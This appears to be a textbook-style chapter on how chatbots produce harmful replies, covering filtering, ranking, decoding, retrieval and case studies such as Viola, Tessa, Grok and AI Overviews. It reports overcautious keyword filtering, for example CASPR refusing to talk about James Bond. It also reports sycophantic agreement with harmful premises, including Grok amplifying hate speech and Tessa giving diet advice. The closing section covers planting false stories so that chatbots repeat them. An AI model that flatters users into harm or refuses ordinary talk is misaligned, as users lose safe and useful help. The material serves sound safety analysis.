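The threat of a shutdown gave teams a reason to filter aggressively, and the rules required them to screen for so many subjects that it is difficult to chat for 20 minutes without mentioning one. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the subjects for the fourth contest: alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence.

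CASPR, a bot from the University of Texas at Dallas, began with a long list of sensitive phrases. It frustrated users by refusing to continue when they mentioned James Bond, because "bond" is a financial term. "Share" caused trouble for the same reason, and the team also had to make exceptions for "oh my god" and "Chinese food."

The team tried two broader fixes. First, CASPR treated a recognized name as a single unit, so that "James Bond" no longer matched "bond." This worked only when CASPR recognized the name. In one test, its recognizers found 63.3% of movie titles and 60.7% of actors.

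The second, riskier fix was to train a model to identify factual questions and treat all of them as safe. This lets a user ask about the price of a government bond, but "How many of these pills can I take with wine?" is also a factual question. A wrong answer could be as dangerous as Siri's alarm was for the participant taking OxyContin. Basu and colleagues say the change is meant to reduce false positives, but do not report how many dangerous questions it let through.

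The University of Southern California team that built the bot Viola had similar trouble with the offensive-speech classifier in Amazon's toolkit. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) report in *Viola* that the classifier flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and "justin you," which looks like a speech recognition error. They replaced it with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that did better on their own test set.

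Viola applied the new classifier to both user messages and candidate replies, with the same threshold. If the user's message was too offensive, the bot gave a prewritten reply that expressed discomfort. If a candidate reply was too offensive, the bot discarded it. Checking user messages prevents some yea-sayer replies because the generators don't answer openly abusive messages, but it doesn't catch polite messages with a hateful or dangerous premise.

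### Ranking generated replies

By 2021, neural generators had improved enough for some teams to rely on them for most replies. Viola's design, which Cho and colleagues call generate-and-rank, keeps the modules and the ranker but changes what the modules contain. Several generators answer the same message, and Viola calls some of Amazon's more than once to get varied candidates. Template-based modules add a few more. Viola removes offensive or repetitive candidates, and the ranker chooses from the rest.

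Not every team made this change. Emora, which won the contest before Viola's, was mainly rule-based. CASPR's developers also tried to plan its conversations, and had it end most turns with a question so that they could anticipate the answer. But when a user said something off the subject that was not a question, CASPR passed it to a neural generator, so the developers could not read the replies to these unforeseen remarks in advance.

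Viola's ranker was a poly-encoder, the compromise between speed and accuracy described in the previous section. Cho and colleagues did not want the ranker to learn only from conversations between people, so they had annotators label about 59,000 of Viola's own candidate replies as good or bad. The annotators judged whether each reply suited a friendly and unbiased socialbot, given the conversation so far. They labeled 48% of the replies as bad, although every reply had already passed Viola's filters. "Bad" included replies that were merely confusing, so the 48% is not a rate of harmful replies.

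Cho and colleagues then tested how often different rankers put a good reply first, using 488 turns they had kept out of the training data.

| Ranker | Good reply ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% |
| Evaluator from Amazon's toolkit | 57.3% |
| Poly-encoder before retraining | 58.2% |
| Poly-encoder retrained with good replies to other messages as negatives | 59.1% |
| Poly-encoder retrained with Viola's own bad replies as negatives | 69.5% |

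The first three rows show that a standard ranker did only slightly better than chance on Viola's candidates, though it did far better on a test with ordinary human conversations. Adding the usual kind of negative example improved the result by less than a percentage point. The large improvement came from showing the ranker answers that people had judged to be bad replies to the same message.

Even the best version of the ranker chose a bad reply about 30% of the time. It had also not learned to detect false statements, because Cho and colleagues told the annotators to assume that every reply was factually correct. A friendly, relevant but medically wrong answer could count as good. Cho and colleagues reasoned that the ranker had no way to check facts, so the generators or additional safeguards would have to do it.

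SpolinBot, the generator that supplied the second-largest number of Viola's replies, was trained on about 68,000 exchanges that follow the "yes, and" rule of improvised theater, in which an actor accepts whatever the other person has just said and adds something to it. The rule makes for lively small talk, and Cho and colleagues used it to help the bot build common ground with the user. However, accepting whatever the user says is also close to the yea-sayer effect.

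A user might say they have stopped taking their heart pills and feel great. Viola had prewritten replies for questions asking for medical advice, but this user has not asked a question. A "yes, and" reply might congratulate them and suggest celebrating. The filter would let that reply through because it contains nothing offensive, and only the ranker could then stop it. Cho and colleagues do not report testing a case like this.

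Other problems were new to the contest or became more common. The generators repeated themselves, contradicted what the bot had said earlier and described a human life that it did not have. Viola had a filter to catch sentences such as "I just got back from getting groceries for dinner." False claims like this are usually harmless, but they come close to the wider definition of the impostor effect.

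Generated replies were also harder to investigate. Cho and colleagues knew which module had written each reply, and they compared the ratings of conversations that used different modules. Developers could use this information to remove a bad module, but it would not lead them to a particular sentence, whereas Amazon's investigation of the foster-parents reply did. Cho and colleagues describe rule-based systems with templates as ideal for traceable improvements.

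They blamed many of Viola's failures on its training data, which came mostly from cooperative people typing to each other. Alexa users spoke in short fragments that the speech recognizer often got wrong, and some talked to the bot only to make it say something objectionable. Reddit threads do include replies to hostile messages, but those replies may be offensive too, so a generator trained on them can learn to answer abuse with abuse.

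## Writing a reply word by word

Viola's generators could write the same bad reply in one conversation after another, because they assembled each reply from probabilities.

### One path through the probabilities

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a conversation c and a reply with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the last of which is the end marker, the formula is:

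P(reply | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose the user who stopped taking their heart pills is now talking to a generative system. The model gives "Please" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, followed by "call" at 0.5, "your" at 0.9, "doctor" at 0.9 and the end marker at 0.8. The reply "Please call your doctor" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 19%. The other 81% is spread over different replies, some of them dangerous.

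Decoding picks one path through these possibilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same conversation normally gets the same reply. Most chatbots instead sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Two settings can make unlikely tokens rarer. Temperature raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so a T below 1 favors likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least p and discards the rest.

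Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. With invented probabilities for the first word of the reply to the heart patient, those settings have this effect:

| First token | Model's probability | After temperature | After top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| "That's" | 36% | 32% | 33% |
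| "Congratulations" | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The system can no longer open with "Congratulations," but it can still open with "That's," which can lead to "That's risky" or "That's great, keep it up." If "great" has a 10% chance of following "That's," about 3 users in 100 will get the second kind of answer. Top-p removes only unlikely tokens, so the system can still produce a dangerous reply made entirely of likely ones.

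Greedy decoding would start with "Please" every time in this example. It would also give the same harmful reply every time if choosing the most likely word at each step led to one. With sampling, a tester can try a message once, see a good answer and approve it, but the next person to type the same message may get a bad one. Estimating how often that happens is a problem for testing before release.

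Nobody can read every reply a generative system could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 tokens, which is a short reply. Iruda's database had about 10⁸ (100 million) messages. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ sequences are gibberish with a negligible probability, but if only one in 10³⁶ made sense, about 10⁵⁸ would be left.

### What later training changes

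The model described so far has only learned to predict text. Before releasing an assistant, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Annotators compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply. Developers then train the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable. They also add training examples in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request.

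A penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones, so that the model still writes fluent text. If R(c, y) is the reward for reply y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

new P(y | c) ∝ old P(y | c) × exp(R(c, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to." Since the exponential is never zero, a reply that was possible before this training is still possible afterwards. Suppose the original model congratulates the heart patient 3% of the time, the reward for doing so is 5 points lower than for any other reply, and β is 1. The rate falls to about 0.02%, which is still about 200 patients in a million such conversations.

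By the same formula, training can also make a harmful reply more likely. If annotators like agreeable replies and the reward for congratulating the patient is 1 point higher, the rate rises from 3% to about 8%. The training therefore makes a system safer only where the annotators recognized the danger.

Refusals are generated text too, and they depend on which requests the developer trained the model to refuse. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the opening words of a novel and asked for an exact continuation. In these tests, from August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and when repeatedly asked to continue, they reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Most experiments with other books still in copyright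 recovered 10% or less. A refusal keeps memorized text from the user but leaves it in the model's parameters, and removing it is a separate task called unlearning.

### The harassment studies

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), of Heriot-Watt University, ran one of the first systematic tests of how chatbots answer abuse in *#MeToo Alexa*. They started from 360,000 conversations between customers and the university's socialbot, Alana, and estimated that users made sexually explicit remarks in 4% of them. From a random sample of these, they wrote 35 prompts of four kinds: questions about gender and sexuality, sexual comments, sexual insults and sexual demands.

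The paper tested the prompts on 11 existing systems. Four were commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana) and four were rule-based chatbots, including ELIZA. The other three, which the paper calls data-driven, were Cleverbot, a neural generator called NeuralConvo and a retrieval system. Six adult chatbots, built to encourage sexual conversation, served as examples of what to avoid.

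Cercas Curry and Rieser also trained a small generative model to find out whether bad data causes bad replies. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit. Swear words had been removed using a handmade dictionary, and word similarity had then been used to look for related material.

Two annotators sorted the 689 responses by type. About 40.5% were nonsensical, including incoherent answers, "I don't know" and no answer. Another 26.1% were negative, such as refusals, scoldings and insults. Flirtation made up 22%, most of it from the adult bots. The commercial assistants mainly avoided answering. The data-driven systems were mostly incoherent, but some repeated the user's insults back, and some gave replies a person could take as flirting.

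The model trained on filtered data did this as well. When a user asked a sexual question about its body, it answered, "How about you ask me?" This is another case of context-dependent harm. Filtering had removed offensive words from the data, but it could not remove every ordinary sentence that sounds suggestive after a sexual remark.

Cercas Curry and Rieser conclude that biased data does not cause the inappropriate behavior, but their experiment is too small to support that. They did not train the same model on unfiltered Reddit data, so the experiment cannot show how much worse it would have been. The filter also checked for profanity but not flirting, and the two annotators who decided what counted as flirtatious were both Western women of similar age. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer who removes profanity from the training data cannot assume the model will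 answer abuse well.

The study cannot show whether retrieval or generation is safer, because it pools the two designs under "data-driven." A follow-up by Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, gives results for each system. They collected 2,441 replies to 109 prompts, left out the ungrammatical and incoherent ones, and asked 472 crowd workers how acceptable the rest would be in a workplace. The workers rated polite refusals highest and flirting and retaliation lowest.

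| Data-driven system | How it produces replies | Average rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot | Reuses stored sentences | 0.414 |
| NeuralConvo | Generates | 0.401 |
| Model trained on filtered Reddit data | Generates | 0.379 |
| Retrieval system | Reuses stored sentences | 0.355 |

Retrieval and generative systems are mixed in this ranking, and the difference between Cleverbot and NeuralConvo was not statistically significant. The bottom two did no better than some of the adult bots, but they failed in different ways. The model trained on filtered data gave flirtatious replies 44% of the time, and the retrieval system retaliated 38% of the time. With only two systems of each design, all trained on different data, these results can't be generalized beyond the four chatbots to retrieval or generation as a whole.

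Alley, a rule-based chatbot for people learning English, received the highest rating, 0.452. It had been prepared for this kind of message and politely refused 31% of the time.

### Copying abuse and agreeing with it

A generative system can also pick up abuse from the conversation, since every token depends on the text before it. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's apology. The company blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts," including extremist ones.

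The old code affected Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to The Decoder, an outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. The Verge Today lists the lines that xAI blamed. One was an instruction to reflect the post's tone, context and language in the reply, and another was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

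These lines would do little harm under a post about football, but under an extremist post they make an extremist continuation more likely. They could have this effect only because the model was already able to write such replies. Preference training had made those replies rare under the usual instructions, and a few new sentences were enough to undo that. The company said that the fault was independent of the language model, which is right in one sense, because the instructions changed and the parameters did not. A test of Grok with the earlier prompt would not have revealed the problem.

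A system can also fail by agreeing with a harmful premise, even if its reply contains no abusive language. This failure corresponds to the yea-sayer effect. In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser warned that developers who judge systems by customer satisfaction could create an echo chamber, in which systems learn to agree with users regardless of what is factually or morally right.

Grok is a later example of this. The Verge Today reports that, according to xAI, the instructions caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. Musk said Grok was too compliant and "too eager to please."

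A model that only predicts text will often congratulate the heart patient, because people tend to answer good news that way. To give a safe reply, it has to assign a higher probability to a less typical response than to congratulations.

### False facts about real people

When a question has only one right answer, a generative system can write a wrong one just as fluently. After "The customer service number is," the likely next tokens are digits, and decoding picks some of them whether or not the training data contained the number.

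In an early case, a GPT-based assistant from the browser company Opera reportedly accused war photographers of war crimes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, listed the case in 2023.

Recent cases often involve private phone numbers. In June 2025, a user in the UK asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, from November 2026, describes a Spanish engineer whose number both assistants had given out. In three months, he received at least eight calls or messages from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. A software developer in Israel started getting customer service calls because of Gemini,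 according to an *MIT Technology Review* article that Gizmodo summarizes.

In each case the phone number was real but did not belong to the business. The error harmed the person who had that number, who was not part of the conversation and could not correct it. The user had no reason to suspect a mistake until a stranger answered.

The model may have memorized a number like this, the assistant may have found it on a web page, or the digits may match somebody's phone by accident. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested for memorization by prompting models with short pieces of training text that came before a personal detail and checking whether they reproduced the detail exactly. They often did so for email and IP addresses but much less often for phone numbers. They were five times more likely to get the area code right than the full number. A model could therefore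 recall the area code and fill in the rest with plausible digits, producing a number that might belong to a stranger in the same area.

True information can be harmful too. A *Gizmodo* reporter asked several chatbots for the reporter's own phone number, and ChatGPT gave one that had been correct for many years. Researchers in the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab are studying how people can use chatbots to find such details about others. These individual cases do not show how often assistants give out private numbers.

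### Repeating training text

Like retrieval systems, generative models can copy existing text, but they do it from their parameters alone. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, each of its tokens becomes very likely after the ones before it, and decoding reproduces the passage to the end.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. They gave chatbots of the time ordinary tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel post, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the output. On average, 8% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. For human-written text on similar tasks, the median was zero.

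Fifty characters is only about eight words, so many of these matches were stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of the outputs containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

The companies had not disclosed their training data, so Aerni and colleagues used the web as a substitute. Barmina and colleagues instead chose three models with public training data, which they could search in full. They prompted the models with everyday sentences that volunteers had written for a language-learning collection, after removing any that appeared in the training data. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, since shorter ones can occur by chance.

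Between 0.4% and 0.9% of the outputs contained such a match. When the team sampled ten outputs for each prompt, 3.3% to 7.2% of the prompts produced at least one. Ten independent draws at the single-output rates would give a similar range, 3.9% to 8.6%, which suggests that many prompts occasionally lead to copying, rather than a few always doing so. A developer who tests each prompt once would miss most of the prompts that can lead to copied text.

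The rate depends heavily on the input. It was 1.4% to 2.8% when the prompt was a sentence from a source similar to the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. When OLMo 3, one of the models, wrote with no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a long match.

Most of the long matches produced without a prompt were harmless text such as software licenses, computer code and templates. The everyday sentences used as prompts led to Bible passages and reading exercises. Text like this appears many times in the training data, so removing duplicates should reduce copying, but it would not eliminate it, because two of the models also reproduced passages that occurred only once. All three were base models, without training on preferences or refusals, so the rates may not apply to a finished assistant.

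More training on other text removed little of what the models had memorized. DFM Decoder was made by further training Comma, another of the three models, on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. Given the same openings from Comma's training documents, Comma produced a long match 13.6% of the time and DFM Decoder 11.4%.

Memorized text can also harm the people who wrote it. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. It argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On November 11, 2025, the court largely agreed. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorized the lyrics and one when the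 chatbot displayed them. Under this reasoning, blocking the output would not end the infringement, because the copy inside the model also infringes.

The court dismissed a further claim over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the authors. So the chatbot had copied some lines and made up others, and a user could not have told which were which. The case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

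### Tessa, before and after generation

Few chatbots have had their stored replies checked as carefully as Tessa, which psychologists designed to help prevent eating disorders in young women. It ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, for which people wrote all the replies in advance.

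Tessa still gave harmful replies. It asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa sent a stored reply saying it was "awesome" that she could recognize a moment of confidence. Another user, asked what she liked about herself, wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa told her to keep recognizing her great qualities.

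Seven reviewers found these replies by reading the transcripts every month. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments, and the review took at most 60 hours. The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral sentences and wrote separate replies for negative answers, with an algorithm choosing the reply based on the tone of the user's comment. In 26,305 comments from March 10, 2020, onward, the team found only minor errors.

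*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used this algorithm. That is fair as a matter of definition, but the algorithm only chose among sentences the team had written, so the reviewers could still read everything Tessa might say.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass changed the software later that year. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.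 Neither disputes that Cass ran the software or that it could write new answers after the upgrade.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits." When Maxwell asked for more detail, Tessa said she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The psychologist Alexis Conason posted screenshots of similar advice, which The Washington Times (2023) quotes. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30.

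The evidence that the generative feature wrote this advice is strong but indirect. KSHB reports that Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, reviewed Maxwell's conversation and concluded that the diet advice appeared to be AI-generated and was not part of the original program. Thompson also said the designers would never have written it. Cass has not published a log showing which part of the software produced the answer.

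Thompson partly blamed people who were trying to trick the chatbot. In an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), she wrote that traffic had risen by 600% and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had gone wrong. That is about 25 messages. But Maxwell asked the kind of question a charity for people with eating disorders should expect, so trickery does not explain the answer she got. A low rate is also less reassuring when the people most likely to ask about weight are the ones the answer could hurt.

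Cass did have safeguards. Rauws told the *Wall Street Journal* (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that the company had restricted the data to authoritative sources and that generated answers came with disclaimers. In this case, Tessa recommended seeing a healthcare provider. The diet advice resembles what many diet programs tell the general public. It was harmful because of who was asking, so a reliable source or a disclaimer could not make it safe.

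Scripted text may have caused trouble again. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws said that this advice was part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team did not write it. The problem was easy to fix, and the advice quickly disappeared from Tessa's replies.

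Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. The generative feature would have to stay off for them to do this by reading the content.

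## Writing from retrieved documents

RAG systems are appealing because people can read the documents a chatbot writes from, but not every answer it might give. The staff of a charity like NEDA, for example, could read a few hundred pages of approved advice and have the chatbot write from those. The documents make some harmful replies less likely, but they can also introduce errors.

### From question to reply

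Suppose the heart patient tells a RAG system about the pills and then asks, "Can I just start again?" The system needs a search query, but the question alone would match pages about diets and video games. The system therefore either searches with the whole conversation or has a language model rewrite the question, perhaps as "restarting heart medication after a week without it." In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) found that searching with only the last message was worse on every measure than searching with the whole conversation.

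The system then searches for matching passages. Developers usually split the documents into short passages beforehand, and the system can score these the way a dual encoder scores stored replies. A slower model, such as a poly-encoder, may reorder the best matches. The system keeps only the top k passages. Shuster and colleagues tried k values of 5 and 25.

Search scores, like a ranker's scores, measure relevance, not truth. A forum post that reads "I stopped mine for a week and just started again" could score higher than a hospital's page about the same drug because it is closer to the question. When documents are split into passages, the search may also return the dose from a leaflet without the warning about restarting in the next passage.

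Finally, the system puts the passages into a prompt with an instruction and the question, and the model writes the reply token by token:

r = G(instruction, documents, question)

Here r is the reply, G is the language model with its decoding procedure, and the question includes the earlier conversation. The model's knowledge is part of G, not an input in the brackets, so the developer cannot leave it out. Telling the model to use only the documents makes other content less likely but does not rule it out.

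In a closed corpus, the developer chooses the documents. Somebody can then read them before release, but they go out of date. One of Shuster and colleagues' models, which searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, described the former footballer Thierry Henry as the current manager of Monaco. He held that job when the copy was made but had since left.

Live web search avoids that delay, but the corpus is whatever the search engine has indexed at that moment. Nobody can review it in advance, and the same question may return different pages next week.

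### Fewer invented facts

Shuster and colleagues at Facebook tested whether retrieval stops a chatbot from inventing facts. They trained the same language model, BART-Large, with and without retrieval on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one of two people could look things up. Researchers from their lab then judged 100 replies from each version, on topics that were not in the training data. They marked whether any part of a reply was false and whether the reply made them want to continue the conversation.

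| Version | Passages | Replies with a false statement | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

Without retrieval, the model wrote that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. It gave the correct year, 1977, when it used retrieval.

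The judges were not independent, and they could see the passage behind a reply, so they probably knew which versions used retrieval. With 100 replies each, the gap between 17.0% and 21.5% could be due to chance, but the drop from 68.2% is far too large to be.

More passages did not make the replies more accurate. One possible reason is that the model mixes them up, and RAG-Token makes this easier than RAG-Sequence does. If P(z) is the weight that the search gives to passage z, RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole reply for each passage and then adds up the results:

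P(reply) = Σ P(z) × P(t₁ | z) × … × P(tₙ | z, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

RAG-Token does the adding at every token, before it multiplies:

P(reply) = [Σ P(z) × P(t₁ | z)] × … × [Σ P(z) × P(tₙ | z, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the search returns leaflets for two drugs and gives them equal weight. One recommends one tablet in the morning and the other recommends two tablets at night. Whichever leaflet the model reads, it has a 90% chance of getting the number of tablets right and the same chance for the time of day. Otherwise, it gives the detail from the other leaflet. RAG-Sequence recommends two tablets in the morning, which neither leaflet does, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. RAG-Token gives each of those two details with a probability of 0.5, so it makes the same recommendation with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

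Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because FiD-RAG also draws on all the passages at once and made the fewest errors with five. But the result is a reason not to add documents just to be safe.

BART-Large is tiny by today's standards. The best recent measurement of the same benefit comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of 950 difficult questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The model being tested has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looks up the source and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead counts replies that use software packages or functions that don't exist.

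| Model | Subject | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All four | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | All four | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Court cases | 33.5% | 35.6% |

Search halved the overall failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking, though each model did slightly worse with search on one subject. These rates probably overstate how much search reduces false claims, because a true claim with a wrong citation also counts as a failure, and a model without search has to cite from memory.

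These error rates are also high because the questions are hard. On FActScore, an easier test that checks the individual facts in a longer text, OpenAI reports an error rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing off and 1.0% with browsing on.

Fan and colleagues also found that, on the three subjects that required citations, error rates were higher in later replies than in earlier ones. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again later. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, so it can treat a source it invented as if someone had supplied it.

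### A joke about pizza

A reply is faithful if its claims come from the documents and agree with them. In May 2024, a user asked Google how to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, recommended mixing nontoxic glue into the sauce. The advice matched an old joke on Reddit. The joke was highly relevant because it answered the same question, and the summary was faithful to it.

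The socialbot that told a user to kill their foster parents had also taken a Reddit post out of context, but the user heard the post's original words. AI Overviews rewrote the joke as a cooking tip in the same neutral style as its other answers, so nothing in the wording showed that the source was not serious.

Bad medical advice is harder for a non-expert to recognize than a recipe that calls for glue. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 compared the Overviews with these lists. In an earlier check, it had agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

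For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. One example was a recommendation to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overviews made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. This rate covers only questions where a physician expected a particular mistake, not all health searches. In emergencies, the Overviews recommended care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

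Most of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost were for omissions rather than false statements. An answer without a necessary warning can be harmful even if every sentence in it is correct. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit on these subjects in which the vast majority of Overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

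Poor sources seem to explain only a little of this. The Overviews cited fewer than half of the pages in Google's ordinary top five results. They favored commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more pages from governments and academic hospitals. But the two sets of pages differed only slightly on standard measures of quality, and these measures were almost unrelated to an Overview's score. Overviews that cited no sources did about as well as the others.

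Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the Overviews, may rely mostly on its own knowledge, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The pages may also be out of date. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not test Gemini without retrieval. If Gemini is relying on its own knowledge, better pages would not fix many of the errors.

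Copying a passage word for word doesn't guarantee a better source either. Google's Featured Snippets, which show an extract from a single page, linked to commercial sites more often than AI Overviews did in the searches that Hu and colleagues examined.

### When misleading sites fill the results

Removing one joke from a corpus is easy, but on some topics most of the available pages are misleading. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. If someone invents a detailed story about an obscure laboratory and nobody else has written about the laboratory, a search for it will find only that story.

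NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated stories from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It warned of "LLM grooming," in which a government floods the web with false stories to get them into training data or search results.

The company's broader audits had similar results. In August 2025, 10 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, the rate was more than 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

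Many chatbots gained access to the web in that year, which may account for some of the increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that they also began answering questions they had previously declined. Some of the increase may therefore come from fewer refusals, since a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood. The overall rates do not separate the two causes.

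Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the 33% figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it. They ran their own test on April 22, 2025, with 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about well-known false claims, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

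Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of these used the links to support the claim, and most of the others cast doubt on it. However, about a third of the rest presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports," which makes them look more credible than they are.

None of the 34 answers came from the three questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the links. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda sites would show up in answers to all kinds of questions.

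The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best to choose subjects that nobody else covers, so successful grooming could produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be doing this, and Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarize the web reinforce them. In general, anyone who can plant text in a corpus can steer the replies a system writes from it.

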